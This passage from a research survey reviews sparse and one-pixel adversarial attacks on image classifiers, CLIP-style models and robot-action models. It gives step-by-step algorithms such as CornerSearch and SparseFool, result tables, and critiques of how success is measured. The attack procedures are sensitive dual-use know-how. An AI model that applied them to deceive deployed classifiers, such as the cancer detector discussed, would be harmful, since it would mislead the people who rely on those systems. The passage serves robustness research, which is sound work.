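| Fast gradient sign | 1,024 | 93.67% | 93% | 90.93% | 90% |

Here confidence rises with the number of changed pixels, as theory predicts. But each row is for a different algorithm with its own objective and stopping rule, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from the extra pixels.

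The same group later tried to limit the size of the changes as well. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, fixed the budget at five pixels and added a penalty on the total change to the fitness function. Their best untargeted results on CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Network | Success | Average confidence | Average change per channel (0–255 scale) |
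|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 72.29% | 88.68% | 20.44 |
| AllConv | 78.24% | 99.85% | 14.76 |
| VGG16 | 61.28% | 73.07% | 22.98 |

In the one-pixel attack on the Kaggle images, the average change to a channel was between 123 and 145 on these networks, roughly half the full range. With five pixels, the attacker got higher average confidence from changes less than a fifth as large. This fits the linear example, where spreading the attack over more coordinates lowers the cap needed for a given margin. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the fitness function and search settings changed along with the number of pixels.

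Independent tests of the five-pixel attack don't show how confident the wrong answers were. *Pixle* (2022), which presents an attack that rearranges an image's own pixels, used the five-pixel attack as a baseline, which succeeded on 64.7% of images with a ResNet18 and 84.5% with a VGG11, both trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison covers success rate, number of iterations and ℓ0 size, but not confidence.

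### An attack that optimises confidence itself

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, ran a one-pixel attack with no confidence threshold for stopping. They attacked a detector that examines breast tissue for mitosis, or cell division, which pathologists use to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The detector takes a 64 × 64 pixel image and returns one score between 0 (normal) and 1 (mitosis). The researchers could see only this score.

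The attack started from images that the detector already classified confidently, with scores of at least 0.9 for mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal tissue. Differential evolution, this time with 200 candidates, searched for the one-pixel change that moved the score furthest in the wrong direction. It stopped when the candidates' scores were nearly equal, or after 100 rounds. The final score should therefore be closer to the limit of what one pixel can do than the figures Su and colleagues obtained with their threshold rule.

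For 1,594 of the 5,343 mitosis images, the search ended right after the initial population, and Korpihalkola and colleagues excluded these from their rates. Among the remaining 3,749, the median score fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The attack brought the score below 0.5 in 91% and below 0.05 in 24%. The excluded searches had moved the score by only 0.06 on average, so nearly all of them must have failed. Counting them all as failures lowers the rates to 64% and 17%.

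With the number of changed pixels fixed, raising the required confidence in the wrong answer from 50% to 95% reduced the number of successful attacks by almost three-quarters. Few experiments have measured this effect directly.

The opposite attack, which tries to make normal tissue look like mitosis, almost always failed. Of 80,725 searches, 80,520 ended right after the initial population. Korpihalkola and colleagues state that 173 of the other 205 (84%) passed a score of 0.5, but they also give a median score of 0.31 for the same 205 images, and these can't both be true. Even if the count of 173 is right, it is only 0.2% of the normal images. The highest score was 0.86, so no attack reached 95% confidence. The researchers suspect the detector has learned to detect large dark blobs, which one pixel can't imitate. The confidence one pixel can produce therefore depends on which wrong answer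 the attacker wants, even for the same detector and kind of image.

### How one pixel can affect the whole network

Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a pattern is present at each position in the image. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) examined how changing a single pixel affects these maps. They ran the original and altered images through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. For each layer, they kept the largest difference at each position and called the result a propagation map.

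In a successful attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the difference began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map.

A changed pixel's effect can spread through the network without changing the answer. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where the attack failed. In one photograph, the effect faded almost completely by the last layer. In a photograph of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%. In a photograph of an airplane, the spread was similar, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 attacks, 318 of them successful, the average difference in each layer was much the same for successes and failures. Propagation maps therefore show how one pixel can reach the output, but they don't predict whether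 the label will flip.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much a failed attack lowered the classifier's confidence. The attacks on the horse and the airplane both count as failures, although the first cut confidence almost in half and the second had almost no effect.

An attack's success depends heavily on which pixel it changes. Vargas and Su took the successful attacks on 5,000 images and applied the same colour change to another pixel of the same image. At a random position, the change still fooled the ResNet 3.1% of the time and LeNet, a much smaller network, 4.9% of the time. At one of the eight neighbouring pixels, the rates were 31.3% and 33.1%. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch, called its receptive field, so neighbouring pixels affect many of the same units. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, not individual pixels.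 That slightly overstates the result, since moving the change by one pixel made it fail about two times in three.

Restricting the attack to the background significantly lowered its success rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, while restricting it to the foreground made little difference.

### The Carlini–Wagner confidence margin

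Su and colleagues check confidence from outside, with a threshold that ends the search. Carlini and Wagner instead built the required confidence into the quantity that their attack minimises. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest raw score among the other classes. If that score is 7 and the target's score is 3, then f is 4. As the target's score rises to match the highest other score, f falls to 0. With κ = 0, f can go no lower, so the search can then reduce the total only by making the change smaller, and it ends close to the point where the label flips. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's score is 20 above the highest other score. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change, and the attack finds a suitable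 value by binary search.

Carlini and Wagner also tested a loss term that, like the Kaggle stopping rule, requires only a target probability of 50%. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, attacks using this term succeeded on 55% to 71% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values valid. The raw-score term with κ = 0 succeeded every time. The probability of the target class barely responds to small changes around the original image, so the 50% term needs an enormous c before the search moves. Once the image has moved, the probability responds much faster, and the same c makes the search give little weight to the size of the change compared with reaching the target class.

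A margin also distinguishes between attacks whose probabilities are almost the same. With ten classes, κ = 10 already guarantees a probability of 99.96%, so raising κ to 20 has almost no visible effect on the reported confidence. But it had a large effect on transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner wanted high-confidence examples because an attacker could make them on an undefended network and use them against a defended one.

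They tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data, and varied κ from 0 to 40. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

They ran these tests with the ℓ2 attack, which can change every pixel, and don't report how much distortion the larger margins required. In a two-class linear model, the smallest perturbation that achieves a margin κ has ℓ2 size (g + κ)/‖w‖₂, where g is the original score gap and w the weights, so each additional unit of margin requires the same amount of extra distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's raw score rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. It is therefore plausible that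 extra distortion is also roughly proportional to extra margin in real networks, at least for small margins. Under a pixel budget, distortion should eventually rise faster, because once the most useful pixels reach the end of their range, any further margin has to come from less useful ones.

### The least measured trade-off

Experiments that fix a pixel budget and then vary κ or the required probability are very hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The trade-off between confidence and the number of changed pixels appears to be the least measured of the trade-offs between the three limits.

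Most sparse attacks, including those by Croce and Hein and the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, require only a changed label. Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack repeatedly calls their ℓ2 attack, so it could use any confidence margin, but they kept the margin, κ, at 0. *EAD* (2017), which penalises both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the change, includes κ as an "attack transferability parameter". An ℓ1 penalty encourages sparse changes but doesn't limit the number of pixels.

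Morshed and colleagues, who reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and very sparse attacks published up to February 2026, list the shift in confidence among the measures that a good evaluation should report. They also criticize the field's evaluation metrics as inconsistent. Existing fixed-budget attacks could provide the missing measurement if they kept running after the label flips and saved the highest target probability found for each image, including the images where the attack fails. One such run per budget would give the share of images that reach 50%, 90% or any other level of confidence, much as the cancer study does for one pixel and two thresholds.

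## Experiments that search for the fewest pixels

If each pixel may take any colour and any wrong answer counts, the attacker only has to minimise the number of changed pixels. In 2019, Croce and Hein fooled an undefended classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 by changing a median of two pixels out of 1,024. Newer attacks are much faster on large images, but many of them count individual colour values instead of whole pixels. Recent papers differ on which attack is strongest.

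### Growing or shrinking the set of pixels

Most early attacks either grow a set of changed pixels or shrink one. JSMA starts with a small set, chosen from its map of influential pixels, and enlarges it until the label changes. LocSearchAdv, a black-box local search, also grows its set but uses only the classifier's output.

Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack starts from a successful ℓ2 attack, which may change every pixel. It then fixes the less important pixels at their original values and attacks again with the rest. The Pointwise attack also removes pixels from a change that already fools the classifier, but it doesn't need the gradient.

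Both approaches can miss the smallest set of pixels, because a pixel that looks useful at the start may be a poor choice once others have changed, and a pixel removed early may have been worth keeping.

### How CornerSearch works

Croce and Hein designed CornerSearch, a black-box attack that needs the raw score of every class, to avoid building on earlier choices. It works as follows on a colour image.

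1. Set each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). These are the corners of the colour cube that give the attack its name. A CIFAR-10 image yields 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 versions, each with one changed pixel.
2. Run all the versions through the classifier. If it misclassifies any of them, stop, because one pixel is enough.
3. Otherwise, rank the one-pixel changes separately for each wrong class, by that class's raw score minus the correct class's. Make one more ranking that uses whichever wrong class scores highest.
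4. Start with k = 2. Draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking and apply them together. The probability of drawing the change in place i is (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, this is 1.99% for first place and 0.01% for last, and three-quarters of the draws come from the top 50.
5. Test 1,000 combinations from each ranking. If one changes the label, stop. Otherwise raise k by one and repeat, up to a limit of 50 pixels.

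With ten classes there are ten rankings, so each value of k takes 10,000 tests. An image that reaches the limit requires 498,192 evaluations in total. The combinations within a batch are independent, so the hardware can process many at once. The average CIFAR-10 image took 3.6 seconds.

CornerSearch measures the effect of fully changing a pixel's colour instead of estimating it from a gradient. But like any method that ranks changes one at a time, it can miss pixels that matter only in combination, because it never combines changes ranked outside the top 100.

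### The 2019 comparison

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five other attacks on Network in Network, using the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10. All counts are in pixels, and each image has 1,024.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Mean pixels | Median pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 | 3.6 s |
| Pointwise | Black-box | 100% | 4.63 | 3 | 22 s |
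| Carlini–Wagner | White-box | 100% | 16.55 | 11 | 283 s |
| SparseFool | White-box | 100% | 16.10 | 12 | 1.0 s |
| LocSearchAdv | Black-box | 97.32% | 38.4 | Not given | 0.7 s |
| JSMA | White-box | 100% | 54.5 | 47 | Not given |

The LocSearchAdv row is less comparable than the others because the attack's code and models weren't available. Croce and Hein therefore copied its results from the original paper and retrained the network for the other attacks. CornerSearch's results were stable, with a median of 2 changed pixels in each of ten runs.

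Two black-box attacks needed fewer pixels than three attacks with full access to the network, probably because gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the error. Suppose an attack changes one pixel's colour by v, and g is the gradient of the gap between the correct class's raw score and the highest other score. The gradient predicts that the gap will change by g · v, but the true change can differ from this by as much as λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ is a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour varies. When a sparse attack moves a pixel across much of its range, the error can be larger than the predicted effect.

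CornerSearch's lead was smaller on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. It changed a median of 7 pixels, compared with 8 for the Pointwise attack, but its mean was higher, at 9.21 compared with 8.82. The Pointwise attack had the lower mean partly because it failed more often, on 7.65% of images compared with 2.62% for CornerSearch.

### Why a mean over successes can mislead

Like average confidence, a mean pixel count over successful attacks only can favour the weaker attack, because the images it leaves out are usually the ones that need the most pixels. Suppose one attack fools three images by changing 5, 10 and 300 pixels, for a mean of 105. Another needs 8 and 15 pixels for the first two images and fails on the third, so its mean is only 11.5 even though it does worse on every image.

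This bias changes the result of Croce and Hein's test on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The images are 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and the classifier, a ResNet-50, got 89 of the 100 test photographs right.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Mean pixels | Median pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 93.26% | 106.7 | 50 | 953 s |
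| SparseFool | White-box | 100% | 143.2 | 101 | 17 s |

CornerSearch succeeded on 83 photographs but found no attack on the other six within this test's limit of 1,000 pixels. Even if we count those six at only 1,001 pixels each, its mean rises to 167, well above SparseFool's.

CornerSearch still has a lower median than SparseFool if every failure counts as infinitely many changed pixels. With at most 100 changed pixels, CornerSearch fooled 64.0% of the 89 photographs and SparseFool 49.4%, so CornerSearch's median is no higher than 100 and SparseFool's is above 100. CornerSearch took about 16 minutes per photograph, since its first step alone tests more than 400,000 altered images.

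Fixing the budget also avoids the bias, because each failure then counts against the attack. Croce and Hein allowed ten changed pixels on another undefended CIFAR-10 network, which classified 88% of clean images correctly. Robust accuracy fell to 57.0% under SparseFool, 15.2% under the Pointwise attack, 7.0% under PGD₀ (their fixed-budget gradient attack) and 2.2% under CornerSearch. PGD₀ took 0.19 seconds per image in the earlier timing test, though it needs a separate run for every budget. On MNIST with 15 pixels, PGD₀ was the strongest of the four, reducing robust accuracy to 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for CornerSearch.

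### σ-zero and a smooth substitute for the count

CornerSearch is too slow for large tests on ImageNet, and gradient descent can't minimise an ordinary count. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all and stays flat after that, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. σ-zero, a white-box attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces it with a smooth function and minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + s),

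where d is the number of coordinates and s is a small constant, set to 0.001. A coordinate that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, one that changes by 0.1 adds 0.91, and one that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. The loss L is the correct class's lead in raw score plus 1 while the answer is right, and zero once it is wrong. The search therefore alternates between finding a misclassified image and reducing the number of changes in it.

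The smooth count has a drawback. It tends to leave many coordinates with tiny changes, which hardly affect the sum but still count as changed. σ-zero removes them with a threshold that adapts to each image:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to valid values.
3. Set every change smaller than the threshold, initially 0.3, back to zero.
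4. Raise the threshold slightly if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it slightly if it is still right.
5. Shrink the step size and repeat, 1,000 times in the main tests. Keep the successful change with the fewest coordinates.

In one example, the classifier still recognized an image of a frog after 2,813 coordinates had changed. Later in the search, it labeled the image a chameleon with 1,381 changes, and in the end 52 changes were enough to cause a misclassification. Much of this reduction comes from the threshold. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the attack changed over 3,000 of the 3,072 coordinates in the median image when it used the smooth count without the threshold, compared with 32 for the full attack.

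The table below compares σ-zero with two other white-box attacks, all untargeted. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. FMN is a fast gradient attack designed to work with several measures of the change's size. The counts are in coordinates, so a median of 11 corresponds to between 4 and 11 changed pixels.

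| Network | σ-zero success within 24 / 50 coordinates | σ-zero median and time | Brendel–Bethge median and time | FMN median and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 83.8% / 99.98% | 16, 0.31 s | 19, 0.77 s | 29, 0.21 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 76.5% / 95.4% | 11, 0.73 s | 16, 4.68 s | 26, 0.59 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 38.6% / 73.0% | 32, 0.43 s | 34, 5.28 s | 52, 0.24 s |
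| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 82.6% / 95.9% | 5, 1.18 s | 7, 232 s | 12, 0.73 s |
| ImageNet, vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50.7% / 65.1% | 23, 5.72 s | 31, 178 s | 58, 4.28 s |

σ-zero found the smallest median on every network and eventually fooled each of them on every image. The Brendel–Bethge attack comes fairly close in count, but on ImageNet it takes 30 to 200 times as long.

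These medians are lower than they would be under Croce and Hein's rules because, as in *AttackBench*, images that the network misclassifies before any attack count as needing zero changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, about 24% of the images seem to fall in this group and the median over all images is 20 coordinates, so only about a third of the correctly classified images can be fooled by changing 20 or fewer. Failed attacks count as needing infinitely many changes, so failing on hard images does not lower an attack's median.

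### When the number of pixels is fixed

Two of the strongest attacks change up to a fixed number of pixels instead of minimising that number. Sparse-RS, the black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for new pixels, also in random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

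Sparse-PGD is a white-box attack. It gives every pixel a continuous score for whether it should be changed, then alternates between gradient steps on these scores and on the colours. If progress stalls, it draws a new set of pixels to change. Its two versions compute the gradient for the scores differently, and neither is better on every network.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and PGD₀ at fixed budgets, and σ-zero outperformed all three in 17 of 18 configurations. With a budget of 24 coordinates on the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS, 66.4% for Sparse-PGD and 38.2% for PGD₀.

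*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a very different ranking. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly after each attack, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack. Budgets are in pixels, and the ImageNet photographs are 224 × 224. GRS is the paper's own white-box attack.

| Network | Pixel budget | PGD₀ | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS |
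|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-18 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 |

The unit of counting probably explains part of the disagreement. Once an attack has changed one channel of a pixel, changing the others does not raise the pixel count, but an attack designed to change few coordinates may leave them unchanged. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) addresses the mismatch with a smoothed count that can work on coordinates, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

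The two comparisons also differ in search length. Cinà and colleagues gave the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, while the newer comparison allowed 10,000 iterations or queries. Sparse-RS keeps only improvements, so once a run has started, continuing it cannot make its result worse. Neither ranking establishes which attack is best in general, and both were produced by researchers testing their own attack.

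Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and whether to set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1. Like Sparse-RS, it then checks the actual loss and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. This check matters more than any other part of the design. In a version that accepted every swap, the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the attack failed rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

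A simplified model in the same paper shows why keeping only improvements helps so much. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack that can change 20 pixels needs to include ten of them to succeed. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, at most about one step in 70 million will produce a successful set of pixels. A search that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

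Real gradients are often nearly this uninformative about the effect of fully changing a pixel's colour. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The gradient was much better at identifying which of the already changed pixels contributed least, so GRS relies on it more when removing pixels than when adding them.

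### Starting from a dense attack

Another way to find a sparse change is to start with a dense one and discard most of it. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, first run ten steps of a dense gradient attack with a magnitude cap of 4/255. They then give each coordinate a weight and minimise the classification loss for the wrong class plus a penalty on the number of positive weights. As in σ-zero, the exact count has no useful gradient, so they approximate the derivative of its jump with a narrow bell curve.

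The remaining coordinates can change by more than 4/255, but each can move by no more than its distance to the nearer end of its range. A value of 0.2, for example, can go down to 0 or up to 0.4. No coordinate can move by more than 0.5.

Lin and colleagues report the average count needed to fool the network on every image, so leaving out hard images cannot lower the average. They call the unit pixels, but their percentages match counts of coordinates. The attack is white-box, and its targeted version aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A dash marks a targeted result that the paper does not give.

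| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 44 | 57 | 69 | 136 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52 | 424 | 102 | 5,132 |
| SparseFool | 76 | 234 | – | – |
| Sparse-RS | 167 | 758 | 244 | 1,293 |

Requiring a particular wrong class raised the new attack's average number of changed pixels by more than half on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on ImageNet, where the average for Carlini and Wagner's attack rose twelvefold. The new attack took 4.6 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a VGG-16 network, compared with 20.8 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 69 for Sparse-RS.

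The claim that this is the sparsest attack available is doubtful, because the comparison leaves out σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and CornerSearch. CornerSearch changes an average of 2.75 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is at most about eight coordinates, far fewer than 44. This doesn't prove that CornerSearch would change fewer coordinates in a direct comparison, which is missing, because it was tested on a different network and could choose colours freely.

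Because so few pixels changed, Lin and colleagues could also examine what each change did. In a photograph of a candle that VGG-16 misclassified as toilet tissue, some changes, which they call "obscuring noise", covered the wick, which the network had relied on to recognise the candle. Others, which they call "leading noise", lay within a shape that the network associated with toilet tissue. The distinction is plausible, but it is based on heatmaps of a few images, and they don't test whether removing either kind alone would restore the correct answer.

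### Vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer. In the two recent comparisons, transformers were among the harder networks to fool. σ-zero had to change a median of 23 coordinates to fool the ImageNet transformer, compared with 3 and 13 for two other robust networks. When GRS changed 50 pixels, the transformer XCiT-S12 still classified 26.4% of photographs correctly, compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for three robust convolutional networks.

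These results don't show that the architecture is responsible. The transformers in these tests had all been trained against attacks, and they may have had better training or higher accuracy to begin with. Also, on CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 classified 8.5% of images correctly under GRS, while one robust convolutional network classified 11.8% correctly.

A larger pixel budget also helped some attacks on the ImageNet transformer much more than others. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 pixels cut the share of images that withstood Sparse-PGD from 30.5% to 15.8%, but for Sparse-RS, a random search, the share fell only from 40.3% to 34.0%. Random search seems to have trouble finding pixels that change this network's answer, even when it can alter twice as many.

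The evidence on vision-language models, which process images and text together, comes from attacks that don't minimise the number of changed pixels. *XSPA* always changes the same 1,532 pixels of a 384 × 384 image, about 1%, and limits how much each one changes. The attacker has white-box access to a CLIP-style model, which classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 93% to 41%, and that of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 97% to 30%. For the photographs on which the attack succeeded, the minimum is at most 1,532 pixels and probably well below that, because the attacker couldn't choose the pixels' positions or set their colours freely.

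*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) extends sparse attacks to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It limits the share of image patches that change, not the number of pixels, so its sparsity can't be compared with the pixel counts for attacks on classifiers. It also allows caps on perturbation size as tight as 4/255.

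### Confidence and colour at the minimum

The *AttackBench* paper describes a trade-off in which a smaller change means lower confidence, and it applies here too. Neither σ-zero nor CornerSearch is designed to make the wrong class more probable once the label has changed. On the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 50%.

Attacks that change very few pixels can still produce confident wrong answers. Changing a pixel to an extreme colour is a large change that can move the image well past the boundary, as it did with the dog photograph in the one-pixel experiments. Lin and colleagues changed four coordinates of an ImageNet photograph to fool VGG-16, and a second network, VGG-19, classified the result as a mink with 97.9% confidence. Unlike σ-zero's loss, theirs keeps falling as the wrong class becomes more probable, which may contribute to the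 high confidence. But this is one selected photograph, and the comparisons of pixel counts by Croce and Hein, by Cinà and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues don't report average confidence, so we can't tell from their medians how many pixels a 90% confident wrong answer would need.

Changes to only a few pixels can still be easy to see. CornerSearch uses only the eight extreme colours, which rarely match the surrounding pixels. Croce and Hein show an ImageNet photograph in which their attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, about 20, and the altered pixels are clearly visible.

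## Experiments that limit both the pixels and the size of each change

When an attack is limited only by the number of pixels it changes, changing a pixel by one grey level counts the same as turning it from black to white. An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible therefore has good reason to change each of them a lot, even though this makes the changes stand out. Croce and Hein regard this visibility as the main problem with such attacks.

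To avoid this, the attacker can keep every pixel within the same distance of its original value, or set a separate limit for each pixel based on how visible a change would be there. Either way, each change has less effect on the classifier, so the attack must change more pixels or it will fail more often. The number of extra pixels needed depends heavily on how the attack searches.

### The same range for every pixel

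SparseFool can work with any range of permitted values. Modas and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. Starting from the current image, run DeepFool, a dense attack, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. At that point, compute the gradient of the wrong class's raw score minus the correct class's. Its entries are the weights of a flat surface that approximates the real boundary.
3. Move the coordinates one at a time, largest absolute weight first and each no further than its limit, until the image reaches the flat surface.
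4. Check the label. The real boundary is curved, so the classifier may still give the correct answer. In that case, start again from the new image.

The attack has one setting, which controls how far beyond the estimated boundary it aims. Aiming just at the boundary changes the fewest pixels, but it takes more rounds and fails more often than aiming further.

SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on all 4,000 photographs, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255. This fooled the networks only 10% to 18% of the time, so most of SparseFool's success comes from choosing the right positions.

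Replacing the limits in step 3 with a narrow range around each original value makes SparseFool's changes less visible. In a test on 100 photographs with a ResNet-101, the attack succeeded on every photograph at every range tested. The number of changed pixels fell as the range widened to about 25 grey levels in each direction (a magnitude cap of 0.1) and then stayed almost constant, so a cap at that level requires almost no extra pixels.

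Large changes can still help some attacks. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) tested several attacks on a ResNet-50 with different caps on the size of each change. With up to 200 coordinates changed, SparseFool fooled the network on 36% of photographs at a cap of 100 grey levels and 33% with no cap. GreedyFool, another sparse attack, improved from 62% to 72% when the cap was lifted. SparseFool's success rate therefore probably levels off because of the way it searches. A large move can take the image to a region where the flat approximation no longer holds, a problem that Modas and colleagues acknowledge. At a cap of 10 grey levels, SparseFool's success rate fell to 12%, so a tight cap weakens this attack too.

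### Allowances that follow the image

Croce and Hein argue that a single cap for the whole image is a poor guide to visibility, because almost any change stands out in an area of even colour such as the sky. The cap would have to be very small to hide changes there, although much larger changes might go unnoticed in grass or fur. In their example pictures, changes were still visible with caps of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet (about 25 and 13 grey levels).

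Their alternative, the σ-map, sets each pixel's allowance from the variation around it:

1. For each colour channel c of pixel i, compute the standard deviation of three values: the pixel's own and those of its left and right neighbours. Do the same with the neighbours above and below.
2. Take the smaller of the two standard deviations. Its square root is σ(i, c).
3. Let the channel take the value x(i, c) · (1 + λᵢ · σ(i, c)), as long as this stays between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses λᵢ between −r and r, where r is the σ-map scale, a constant for the whole image.

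Suppose a channel has the value 0.5, with 0.4 and 0.6 on either side and 0.3 and 0.7 above and below. The horizontal and vertical standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.16. The square root of the smaller one is 0.29, so at a σ-map scale of 0.4 the channel can change by up to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.06, or about 15 grey levels.

In an area of even colour, both standard deviations are zero and the pixel can't change. The same is true next to a perfectly vertical edge between two even colours. A pixel there differs from the neighbour across the edge but matches the ones above and below, so the smaller standard deviation is zero. Croce and Hein protect these pixels because a change that breaks a straight line is easy to see, even if the new colour is close to that of a neighbour. Along a diagonal edge or in a rough texture, the values vary in both directions, so the attacker can change the pixel somewhat.

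The square root increases small allowances by a larger factor than large ones. A standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.1, while 0.25 becomes 0.5. The attacker can therefore make larger changes in areas of slight texture, but still cannot change completely even areas.

All three channels of a pixel share the same λᵢ, so the pixel mainly becomes lighter or darker instead of taking on a new colour. If σ(i, c) is the same for all three channels, the colour's saturation doesn't change either. For greyscale images, the attack adds the allowance to the original value or subtracts it.

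Croce and Hein adapted both of their attacks, CornerSearch and PGD₀, to these limits. σ-CornerSearch tests two versions of each pixel, the lightest and the darkest that the map allows, instead of the eight colours that CornerSearch tests. Like PGD₀, σ-PGD is a gradient attack that projects onto the permitted images, but it adjusts only one number, λᵢ, in each pixel.

The σ-map helped hide the attack on the ImageNet photograph in which about 20 altered pixels (0.04%) had been clearly visible. With the map, the attack changed about 1,350 pixels (2.7%), almost 70 times as many, but the changes are hard to find even in an enlarged view. Another version, with a single cap for the whole image, also changed 2.7% of the pixels, and those changes are easy to see, so in this example the location of the changes mattered as much as their number.

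The σ-map also makes attacks fail more often. Croce and Hein give a success rate of 50–70% on standard models, but their detailed results suggest that this range applies only to σ-PGD. Judging by the accuracy of their undefended networks before and after the attacks, σ-PGD succeeded on about 50% of MNIST images with a budget of 50 pixels and 69% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 100. σ-CornerSearch succeeded on only about 19% and 41%, respectively. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the versions without the map succeeded on 92% (PGD₀) and 98% (CornerSearch) of images with a budget of only ten pixels.

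σ-PGD succeeded more often than σ-CornerSearch, but its changes were easier to see. It always uses its whole pixel budget, while σ-CornerSearch usually changes only a few pixels. σ-PGD also sometimes makes one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker, which increases the contrast between them. Lowering the σ-map scale, from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, made σ-PGD's changes less visible but reduced its success rate. Most of the pictures Croce and Hein use to show that the changes can't be seen come from σ-CornerSearch, not from σ-PGD, which had the 50–70% success rate.

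GreedyFool, which Dong, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a trained network to produce a distortion map, which rates how noticeable a change would be at each position. The attack combines this map with the gradient to find changes that affect the classifier but are hard to see. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, describe the search as two greedy stages, one that adds changes with large gradients and one that removes unnecessary changes. GreedyFool is fast, but Zhu and colleagues found that it often gets stuck in a poor solution.

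### Choosing positions and sizes together

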